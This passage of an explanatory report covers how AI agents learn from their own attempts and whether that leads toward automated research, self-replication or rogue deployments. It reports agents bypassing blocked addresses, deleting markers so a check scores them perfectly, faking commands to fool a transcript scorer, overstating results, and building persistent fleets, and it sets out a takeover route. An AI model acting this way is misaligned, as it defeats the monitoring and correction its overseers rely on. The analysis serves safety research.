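OpenAI has some evidence that the first kind of remedy works. The agents in July ran with short, general instructions of the sort it uses to test research models. Its products come with much fuller ones, including instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level with the harness and instructions from ChatGPT and, in preliminary experiments, with those from Codex.

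This is a large effect for a change that doesn't alter the model's weights, and it counts against the idea that these models are determined to break out. However, the result comes from the company whose products it reflects well on, and "could fall" may describe the best case rather than the typical one.

The remaining risk depends on the original break-in rate. If a model broke into infrastructure in 10% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave a rate of 0.1%, or one run in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in would be 39% over 500 independent runs and 99.3% over 5,000. For comparison, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July.

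Codex also has an optional review mode, in which a second model checks commands that need special permission before they run. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It would be less useful against some of the behavior the Cornell researchers saw, because an agent needs no special permission to write a misleading report. When a web page was missing, their Codex agents made 80 false or unsupported claims in 120 runs.

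## Learning from its own attempts

The Claude Code agent that bypassed a blocked web address in the Cornell tests also saved instructions for doing it again. Any later agent that read them could use the bypass without having to find it. Premise 4, that an agent changes after its developer has tested it, is about this kind of carry-over.

An agent learns from its own attempts only if what it saves from them changes what it does later. It can also fill a disk with notes that it never opens again.

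### Where a lesson can be stored

Suppose an agent that processes a company's invoices discovers that one supplier puts the day before the month in its dates. It could store this lesson in any of four places.

| Place | What the agent keeps | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The mistake and its correction, in the growing prompt | Until the job ends or compaction drops it | Anyone who has the record of the job |
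| Memory | A note about the supplier's dates | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note | Anyone who can open the file |
| Saved tools and procedures | A program that converts the dates, or an extra step in the harness | Until someone removes or replaces it | Anyone who can open the file and read code |
| Weights | Small changes to many of the numbers in the model | Until someone retrains the model or restores an older copy | Whoever holds the weights, but the lesson isn't legible in them |

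The first two can overlap, because an agent continues from a summary when its prompt gets too long. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training put unauthorised instructions into such summaries, at least one of which changed what the model did next.

Ren and colleagues describe changes to the model's weights as slower and more stable, and changes to everything around it as faster and easier to undo. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that a lesson stored deeper in the agent can influence more of its decisions, which also makes the lesson's effects harder to trace. A note about one supplier's dates affects little else. If the model learns the same lesson through training, it may misread other suppliers' dates, and nobody will be able to trace the error to a line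 in a file.

### The general form

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as four parts that can each change: a model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow. The workflow is the order in which the agent does things, such as writing three answers and then choosing one. After each task, there is a record of what the agent did and some feedback on how well it went. An update rule, *f*, uses these to produce the next version of the agent:

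new agent = *f*(old agent, record, feedback)

The rule may change one part or all four, and the new agent then does the next task. People usually design *f* to improve task performance, so behaviour that the feedback doesn't measure, such as refusing to help a criminal, can become more or less common without *f* correcting it.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish changes to an agent from changes to its work. They don't count AlphaEvolve as self-evolving because it improves the programs it is given but stays the same itself.

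### Written lessons

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built an early agent that learned by writing advice to itself.

1. The agent attempted a task.
2. An evaluator judged the attempt. Depending on the task, this was a comparison with the right answer, a simple rule, a language model or a set of tests that the agent had written.
3. If the attempt had failed, a model read the record and wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong and what to try instead.
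4. The harness added the explanation to the agent's memory, and the agent tried the same task again.

The memory usually held between one and three explanations, because the models of the time could read so little text at once.

One test used 134 household tasks in a text-based game, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The evaluator stepped in if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. In a common failure, the agent followed a long plan as if it were carrying an object it had never picked up. With written lessons, it completed 130 of the tasks within 12 rounds, whereas without them it stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On a set of short programming problems, Reflexion scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

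The lessons helped the agent more than just rereading its last attempt. On questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues found that Reflexion's accuracy was 8 percentage points higher than that of an agent that could reread its latest attempt but had no explanation of it.

However, the agent was retrying tasks it had just failed. This is good evidence that a model can correct itself from written advice, but little evidence that the advice would help with a different task a month later. Voyager's library of Minecraft programs is better evidence that what an agent saves can help with different tasks, since the library helped it make objects it had never made before.

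### Training on tasks the model sets itself

A model can also learn by training on problems it invents. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model takes turns as the proposer, which sets problems, and the solver, which answers them. All the problems are about short computer programs.

1. The proposer writes a program and an input for it.
2. The computer runs the program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output. This also produces the correct answer.
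3. The solver gets the problem with one piece missing and tries to supply it.
4. The computer checks the solver's answer by running code.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the weights. It rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

Suppose the program reverses a word and removes the first letter of the result, so that "table" becomes "lbat". In one kind of problem, the solver gets the program and the input and has to work out the output. In another, it gets the program and "lbat" and has to find an input that produces it, so either "table" or "tabla" is correct. In the third, it gets several inputs and their outputs and has to write the program.

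The reward in step 5 keeps the problems at a useful difficulty. The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right, so it has to find harder problems as the solver improves.

The trained models beat earlier ones that had learned from tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. One of the trained models, with 7 billion parameters, gained about 10 points on average across programming and mathematics tests, although nobody had given it any mathematics problems to train on.

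This method needs the computer because running the code shows whether the model was right. It therefore works only in subjects where a machine can check the answer, and it requires access to the model's weights.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are nearly impossible to find for practical software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether each change helped instead of requiring a proof.

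Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with one simple agent. It then repeats four steps.

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and those that have produced few new versions.
2. A model reads the record of a problem the agent failed to solve and proposes a change to the agent's code.
3. The agent edits its own code to make the change.
4. The system tests the new version on coding problems, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

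The archive keeps mediocre versions as well as the best one, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to one that does. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on problems from SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. On a second set of problems, in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model's weights did not change. The improvements included better tools for editing files and making several attempts at a problem before choosing one.

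*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports a similar result for a different agent that edits its own code. The agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random sample of SWE-bench Verified.

These gains started from a low score. In tests by Xia and colleagues later in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified using only a command line. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a better model with a plain harness outscored a weaker one that had gone through 80 rounds of improving its harness. This doesn't show whether such improvements compound.

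In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to stop an agent from pretending it had run a tool. Their check searched the agent's records for special markers. One version of the agent removed the code that produced the markers, so the check had nothing to detect and gave it a perfect score. The researchers found this because they had kept a record of every change.

### Training on a single problem

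Training normally prepares a model for many problems. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues trained a model on its own attempts at a single problem to try to beat the best known solution (*Learning to Discover at Test Time*). They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights.

1. The system chooses eight earlier solutions to build on. It favours those that have led to the best results, with a bonus for promising ones it has rarely tried.
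2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each, 512 in all, and a scorer rates them.
3. Training shifts the weights towards the attempts that did best.
4. After 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, the system returns the best solution it has found.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would try to raise the average score. But only one attempt has to break a record, and it doesn't matter if the rest are terrible. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore used a measure that gives more weight to high scores:

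value = log(average of *e*^(*βR*))

Here *R* is an attempt's score, and *β* sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose one approach always scores 5, while another scores 10 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. Their average scores are 5 and 1, so ordinary training would favour the first. With *β* = 1, the formula gives 5 for the first and 7.7 for the second, so training moves towards the second.

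| Problem | Best human result | After training on the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of a calculation on an A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,531 microseconds | 2,198 microseconds |
| The same calculation on a newer H100 chip | 1,371 microseconds | 1,161 microseconds |
| A past programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from data on single cells (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |
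| A number-theory problem posed by Paul Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |

The margins range from less than half the running time to about a hundredth of a percent in the programming contest. Each run cost around $500, so this kind of learning is not limited to large companies.

Training for so long doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that on another set of programming tasks, in an experiment with only 320 attempts, a model did best after one or two rounds of training and then got worse. The paper suggests that models soon run out of things to learn when most attempts earn some reward, and need longer when useful results are rare. It also points out that Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't compare their method with a model that skipped this training but used the same total computing power. They did match the number of attempts, but training adds to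 the computing power used for each one.

In October, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) proposed a version that uses less compute by training only a small model. The small model generates a suggested direction, and a larger model writes the solutions.

These systems are used to find a record-breaking solution, and the specially trained weights are only a means of finding it. An operator could discard the weights afterwards, and later agents would then have the solution but nothing else learned in training.

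### How learning can weaken safety

All these methods reward or keep what scores well. Shao and colleagues studied what happens to behaviour that the scores don't measure. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's own learning changes it in harmful ways, without an attacker. Lin and colleagues' case study had not tested for misevolution. Shao and colleagues looked at each of the four parts of an agent in turn.

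The first agent ran on the largest version of Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters. It worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised its attempts as strategies, which it kept in memory for later use. The researchers then gave it 160 requests to write malicious software, with and without the strategies in its prompt. The agent refused 159 requests (99.4%) without the strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them. The number it carried out rose from one to 33. With the strategies, it neither refused nor completed the other 40.

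The weights were the same in both conditions, and the strategies came from repairing ordinary software. The researchers suspect that the agent relied too much on past experience. A prompt full of coding advice may also make any request look like another coding job, whatever the advice is. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, it refused 66.9% of requests, which fits either explanation.

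The second memory experiment tested whether agents would learn the wrong lesson from their past ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In one, refunds had led to high ratings, so the agent offered a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. In another, calm reassurance had worked well before, so the agent told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. This is reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. On average, the seven models made unsafe choices like these in 71.8% of cases with the memories and in none without them.

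The researchers wrote these memories to be misleading, so the figure doesn't measure how often real agents draw such conclusions. They also ran a simulation in which a customer-service agent gathered its own memories over 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it was granting refunds far too readily. The test was small, with ten questions at each check, but it suggests that a single rewarded mistake can change an agent's behavior abruptly.

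Training that updated the models' weights caused a more gradual decline in safety. The researchers tested models trained with Absolute Zero and another that had learned from planning tasks in environments it generated itself. All of them became less safe, and the researchers found that this can happen even when the self-made training material contains nothing harmful. They also repeated the Absolute Zero training for 200 steps, checked safety every ten steps, and saw it gradually fall throughout.

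A third kind of agent operated a computer by looking at the screen and practised on tasks built around its own failures. After this training, it followed harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on fraudulent websites that it had previously avoided. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

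To test whether agents make tools that are unsafe to reuse, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive file, and might save a program for doing so. The second archive could contain a file crafted to overwrite the computer's list of user accounts, so a careful program would check for such files.

The paper's introduction reports a rate of "over 76%" for creating and reusing flawed tools, which is the result for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight models. The average was 65.5%, and it combines two problems. In 34.5% of cases, the tool itself was flawed. In the other 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Testing each new tool before saving it would catch only the first problem.

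The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, 371 times in all, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time, and GPT-4o refused 0.27%. When the prompt told agents to check whether a project was safe first, the best model's refusals rose to 69%, though nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through. Most of the failures therefore came from agents not checking the code, which is easier to correct than being unable to recognise that it is malicious.

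**Workflow.** In the last experiment, an automatic system spent 20 rounds rearranging how an agent solved coding problems. The best arrangement was a harmless-looking one in which the agent wrote three solutions and combined them into one. The step that chose between solutions favored detailed ones, and detailed malware is more dangerous than a sketch. The agent refused 36.3% of requests for malicious software before the change and 5.6% after it.

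A sentence or two of added instructions improved the results but never restored them.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding strategies in memory | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow tuned for coding | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Hand-written memories | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

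Many of the models tested were already old when the study came out in September 2025. GPT-5, one of the newest, made the fewest unsafe choices in the memory test, so later models may resist better. Language models did much of the judging. The researchers call for larger tests in realistic settings.

Even with these limits, the study is the strongest direct evidence here for premise 4. A developer who tested the coding agent before its first round would have found that it refused almost every request for malware, but that result would have been badly out of date three rounds later. In most of these experiments, though, the harm began with a person's request or an attacker's code, so they show that the agent became easier to misuse, not that it developed goals its operators don't share.

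### An agent that retrained its own model

In all of those experiments, people had set up the agent's learning process. On September 16, 2026, the AI security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes an agent that decided to train its own model.

Some companies run a model with public weights on their own machines and use it for several purposes. Irregular built a small system like this, in which one copy of the model powered an application that translated plain-language requests into database commands, and another powered a coding agent that maintained the application. Irregular had invented the database language, kelp, so the model could not have seen it before. The application got none of the test requests right.

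Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training software and the means to deploy a new model. It traced the errors to the model, trained it on kelp and replaced the old version. Because the application and the agent loaded the same weights, this also replaced the model that future versions of the agent would run on.

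Teaching the model a language it didn't know was a sensible repair, and an engineer might have done the same. The agents were more likely to propose training when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when the application had a clear fault they could fix instead. Capable models sometimes proposed it even when nothing in the task or code hinted at it, though they often had trouble completing the whole update. None of this suggests that the agent was trying to change itself.

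The side effects are more worrying than the motive. Irregular showed that a model updated in this way could memorize confidential information from the training material and repeat it after the original was no longer available. In another demonstration, the training removed a refusal that the model had previously learned. Everyone who used the shared model then got the altered version, including people uninvolved in the original task.

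The finding applies only where an agent can reach its own weights, which most people's agents can't. Irregular recommends that companies hosting their own models treat permission to train and approval of the resulting model as separate decisions. An agent allowed to repair the software would still have to stop before deploying a new model.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) examines models' edits to their own weights, including attempts to repair a damaged copy.

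### Are notes in a file real learning?

One objection to premise 4 is that most of these agents haven't learned anything, because they only store information in a file, and deleting it would leave the model exactly as it was before. Yuksekgonul and colleagues make a similar point about systems such as AlphaEvolve, which feed past attempts back to a model whose weights stay fixed. They compare the model to a student who never takes in the ideas behind an assignment.

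There is evidence that training adds something that files don't. *SIA-W* describes an agent that first improves its own prompts, tools and harness, and then trains its weights. On a test of classifying criminal charges, training the weights raised the score by 16 percentage points over the first stage alone. A file also helps only if the agent finds the right note when it needs it, which it may fail to do when it has ten thousand notes.

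The objection is a good reason to doubt that an agent could become a great scientist by keeping notes. It is much weaker against premise 4, which concerns whether the agent's behaviour changes after testing. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused 72 fewer requests for malware with the same weights, and Voyager's saved programs changed what AutoGPT could do. Changes like these can make a developer's test results wrong whether or not the agent "really" learned.

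Zhou and colleagues propose a test for self-evolution that doesn't depend on where the agent stores what it learns. They would compare an agent that keeps its updates with a copy that doesn't, on new tasks and under the same conditions, and count losses as well as gains. The agent would qualify as self-evolving only if it did better because of what it kept. They find that most evaluations still measure success on individual tasks, so there is good evidence that a few rounds of experience can change an agent, but much less about what happens over months of ordinary work.

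Where a bad lesson is stored affects how easily an operator can undo it. An operator can read a note and delete it. An operator can also restore an old copy of the weights, if someone kept one, but that discards the good lessons along with the bad. Files are easy to inspect only while there are few of them. tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) observes that with ordinary software, a company knows what it is running because people approved each change. Once an agent edits its own code, explaining why it behaved differently from the day before may require a record of every edit since its release.

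## From these abilities to more dangerous systems

Premises 1 to 4 describe agents that people already run. Premise 5 is a forecast that these abilities together bring us closer to systems that could do AI research, persist without permission or resist correction. Much of the disagreement about this forecast comes from people picturing different systems.

### Three destinations

In automated AI research, agents improve AI models with little or no human help. In self-replication, an agent gets its own model running on machines its developer doesn't control. In a rogue deployment inside an AI company, agents work on the company's machines for purposes nobody there has authorised.

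| Destination | What a computer supplies | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | A place to write code and run experiments | Judgement about what to try, and a great deal of computing power |
| Self-replication | A command line and a network connection | The model's weights, machines that can run them, and money to pay for the machines |
| Rogue deployment | A way into the company's internal systems | The ability to start agents, secrecy, persistence and a motive |

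Each of these can happen without the others. An automated researcher might do excellent work and still stop whenever its operators asked. An agent that copied itself to a rented server would not become better at research by doing so.

A rogue deployment can skip the hardest part of self-replication, because the weights are already loaded on the company's machines. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July attack, made this point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ajeya Cotra*, 2026). Agents that obtained an employee's credentials could set up a deployment with a huge amount of computing power nearby.

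### When improvements compound

Automated research worries people mainly because of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each AI system helps build a better one, which then does the same. How far the loop goes depends on whether the gains persist from round to round.

Suppose each round raises ability by 20%. The gains compound, so ten rounds multiply ability by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. If the first gain is 20% but each later gain is half the previous one, ability grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on, which levels off about 46% above the starting point.

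| Rounds | Ability if every gain is 20% | Ability if gains halve each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 1.46 |

After two rounds the difference is small, and nobody can measure a model's ability precisely enough to be sure of it. The table also doesn't show how long each round takes. If every round takes a month, ten rounds take ten months. If the first takes a month and each later round takes twice as long as the one before it, ten rounds take about 85 years.

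Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives three conditions for the loop to accelerate: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not cancel the gains. A constant 20% improvement per generation meets the second condition, because 20% of a larger number is more. The newsletter predicts that friction will keep all three from being met, so that progress will look more like a straight line in hindsight, but it still predicts that AI will cause great upheaval within a few years.

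Some of the friction comes from work that agents can't do. If agents do half of a project ten times as fast and people do the other half at their usual pace, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would only double its speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) accepts this reasoning and predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of OpenAI researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It names computing power as another limit.

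### Where the companies draw the line

The leading AI companies have each defined the point at which self-improvement calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI set two levels in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches "High" when its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a research agent better than any human scientist. The other would be a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

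Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to set a threshold at models that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The third version, from February 2026, raises that threshold to AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields, including AI, where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. A separate threshold for sabotage covers models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive systems.

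The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a level for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Another level is for AI that can replace any Google team working on improving AI at about the same total cost, so an agent that matched the team but cost ten times as much wouldn't reach this level.

A company can confirm that it has crossed a threshold based on several months of fast progress only after those months have passed. OpenAI's alternative sign, a superhuman research agent, could appear earlier but is harder to test for. Except for Anthropic's sabotage threshold, these definitions are based on how much research a model can do. An agent could fall well short of all of them and still be able to keep a few hundred unauthorised copies running.

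### How much of the research agents can do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Until June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours in total than the people did. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because agents were answering the questions. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research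 priorities.

OpenAI gave newer figures in November in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

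These figures are more informative than most test scores because they come from real tasks in researchers' daily work. But the researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably hand over harder ones as agents improve. A 46% success rate is also far from independent research. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects any mistakes, an agent has about a 2% chance of getting all five right. At 90% per task, the chance would be 59%, so another doubling of the success rate would help with whole projects far more than the last one did.

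METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which each participant had eight hours to make a training script run as fast as possible, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so changing only the model made them 1.8 times as fast. However, progress was easy to measure by the script's running time, and participants did not have to choose what to work on.

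Whether agents have the judgement for research is harder to settle, because two tests from October 2026 seem to point in opposite directions.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported that the best attempt by these models, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though the agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still fell short of it. In the full report, Owen answers the title's question with a plain no.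 The test covered only one invention, though, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match a good recent paper on demand.

The other test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measured how well a model chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. *TasteVal* compared it with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

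The two results are consistent if choosing a good next experiment is easier than coming up with an idea worth a whole line of experiments. Epoch AI's tests on its own office work suggest something similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models it describes met the group's standard for employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. METR's staff report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

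An agent with good judgement would still need computing power. OpenRSI, a project that scores research agents on real model development, lists sample tasks in which a single run takes between 5,815 and 20,864 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. On one chip, the longest would take more than two years. A customer's agent with a rented machine can't do much of this work, however capable it is, whereas an agent inside an AI company can finish the same run in a day if someone gives it a thousand chips. The *TasteVal* result matters most here, because a researcher who needs less than half the computing power per discovery can make more than twice as many discoveries with the same chips.

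The case for premise 5 is therefore strongest for AI research that has a clear score, and it is getting stronger each month. The evidence indicates that AI systems cannot yet do research without people, and none of it shows whether gains compound.

### Copying itself to other machines

*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four jobs. An agent has to get resources such as money and rented machines, copy its weights out of the developer's systems, install them somewhere else, and keep the new copy running. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups to test parts of these jobs separately.

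Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to nine. Models could rent a machine from a cloud company, write a program that spreads itself and copy weights past simple security. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up a copy that would last. The researchers concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating on their own but were improving fast.

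By the end of that year, the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that two leading models had scored above 60% on its self-replication tests. It thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it had seen no model try one unprompted.

Some of the obstacles to a model copying itself onto other machines are physical. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 22 hours, and a company that limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed can make the transfer take three months. If renting a machine big enough for the model costs $20 an hour, each copy has to earn or steal about $175,000 a year. And if cloud companies find and delete half of the copies every week, the rest have to double in number each week to keep the total steady.

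The July attack provides newer evidence about some of these jobs than any laboratory test, and its target was a real company that was trying to remove the intruders. The agents had already taken over another firm's rented cloud machine to reach the internet. Inside Hugging Face, they built what the company's technical report, quoted by Patel in the interview, called a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes". Deleting the agents' programs one at a time would not have worked, because other programs would have restarted them, and Hugging Face wiped and rebuilt one of its main clusters of machines. The models of early 2025 struggled with this kind of persistence. But the fleet seems to have consisted of programs the agents controlled from OpenAI's machines. No public account shows the agents taking their own weights, which they would need to replicate.

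An agent might not need to steal its own weights. Cotra suggests that agents could instead set up a model with public weights outside the company and instruct it to help them. They would still need machines and money to run it. The helper would be weaker than the agents that started it, and how much weaker depends on how far public models lag behind.

### Cotra's judgement on the July attack

Two days after METR published its investigation, Cotra wrote that the attack seemed to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* spread the line widely. Cotra was estimating how far agents had advanced toward takeover, not how likely it was. Her starting point was the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that its code would pass. Since then, agents had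 begun to act in greater numbers, cooperate, pursue larger and longer projects, and deceive. She thought another jump of the same size could give agents a strong motive to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company.

Some readers took her to be predicting a takeover within six months. On September 1, the economist Tyler Cowen complained of people reacting in "very dramatic fashion", and gave as an example a commentator who feared a takeover "within months", according to Society Speaks' *The Hugging Face hack* (2026). Two days earlier, Cotra had expanded her post in response to questions. Her six-month estimate was for the first step only, the ability to establish a hidden deployment, and in the interview she attached a condition to it: unless companies improve their security dramatically. The rest of the route has no date. It goes roughly like this:

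1. Agents stuck on an impossible task find a way to start other agents on the company's machines, with monitoring switched off.
2. The new agents have no assigned task or budget to limit them, so they work full time on helping the first ones.
3. Each time the company trains a new model, they try to recruit it, by sending it instructions or by tampering with its training data.
4. They interfere with the tools that could expose them.
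5. The company hands over more and more of its research to AI, until the hidden group in effect controls how future systems develop. Governments and armed forces rely on those systems by then.

The July agents partly completed the first step by collecting general-purpose resources that might be useful later, much as Omohundro had predicted. Cotra thinks that if one of them had found a way to launch more agents, it would have posted the method on the message board. They lacked the permissions to launch any in the week METR studied. A separate group of agents then gained "full administrator access to a research cluster" at OpenAI between July 13 and 19. Patel points out that the public evidence does not rule out a lasting rogue deployment from that period, or even stolen weights. He doubts either happened, because the results would have been hard to miss.

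The agents fell furthest short on secrecy. They hardly thought about people, and the group with administrator access was so noisy that it set off OpenAI's alarm and soon lost that access. Cotra calls this weakness the most important mitigating fact, but a fragile one. The agents had read that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts, so they focused on deceiving it. More than a dozen of them worked out how to run one command while the record showed another, and at least 96 of the transcripts METR received contain commands faked this way. Cotra thinks that if the agents had read that human reviewers would check for cheating, as they do at METR, they would have started equally ambitious projects to deceive humans. For example, they might have read the staff's Slack messages to see whether anyone had noticed them.

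That is a guess about an experiment nobody has run, and most of the argument depends on it. But the guess has a sound basis. The agents got their idea of whom to deceive from something they had read, and the skills they used on the scorer are close to those they would need to fool a person.

There is much less evidence for the later steps. As far as anyone knows, no agent has recruited a newly trained model into a hidden group. Such a group would also have to stay unnoticed through many changes to the company's systems, although general confusion would make it harder to detect. Cotra says METR's own analysis agents made so many innocent mistakes that a deliberate one might have looked like just another accident.

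### Plausible text and dangerous tools

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Newport sees no drive towards takeover in any of this. He points out that Tesla's driving software has never decided to ignore traffic laws for its own ends, and that Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, has never tried to talk an opponent into giving it internet access. In the systems that misbehaved, a language model chooses the actions in an agent loop. A language model learns to produce plausible text, and stealing the answers is a plausible continuation of a story about a hacking challenge, even though a junior engineer would know that it defeats the purpose of the exercise. Newport compares the arrangement to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog, which would not be rebelling if it jumped the fence.

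This explains well why an agent might first think of cheating, but less well why about 1,200 agents kept at it for days, tracked who owed what to whom, and gave up their own chances for the sake of an experiment. OpenAI had also trained the main model to persist by rewarding success, so the model learned only partly by predicting plausible text. The economist Noah Smith emphasizes this kind of training in his newsletter, Noahpinion, describing agents whose makers told them to pursue a single goal relentlessly.

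Premise 5 may not depend on who is right about motives. Even if a language model only produces "plausible" text, an agent that reads a message board full of plans for a hidden deployment may well continue them. Newport's remedy is more drastic than most of Cotra's. He would stop building agents that carry out a language model's plans unsupervised, and use other kinds of AI.

### AI as normal technology

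The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) raise a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that, like electricity or the internet, it may transform the world but remains a tool, rather than a separate species with a will of its own.

Narayanan applied the idea to self-improvement in a conference keynote in July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face became public. In Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, he accepts that companies may achieve some form of recursive self-improvement in the laboratory. But he argues that self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic transformation and superintelligence are separate things, and that none of them implies another.

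His historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. The large gains came some 40 years later, after they had rearranged the whole building around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained people. On this account, Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" would disappoint its employers in the same way. O'Reilly reported in 2025, citing OpenAI's chief executive, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using its reasoning models on a given day, long after the models became available.

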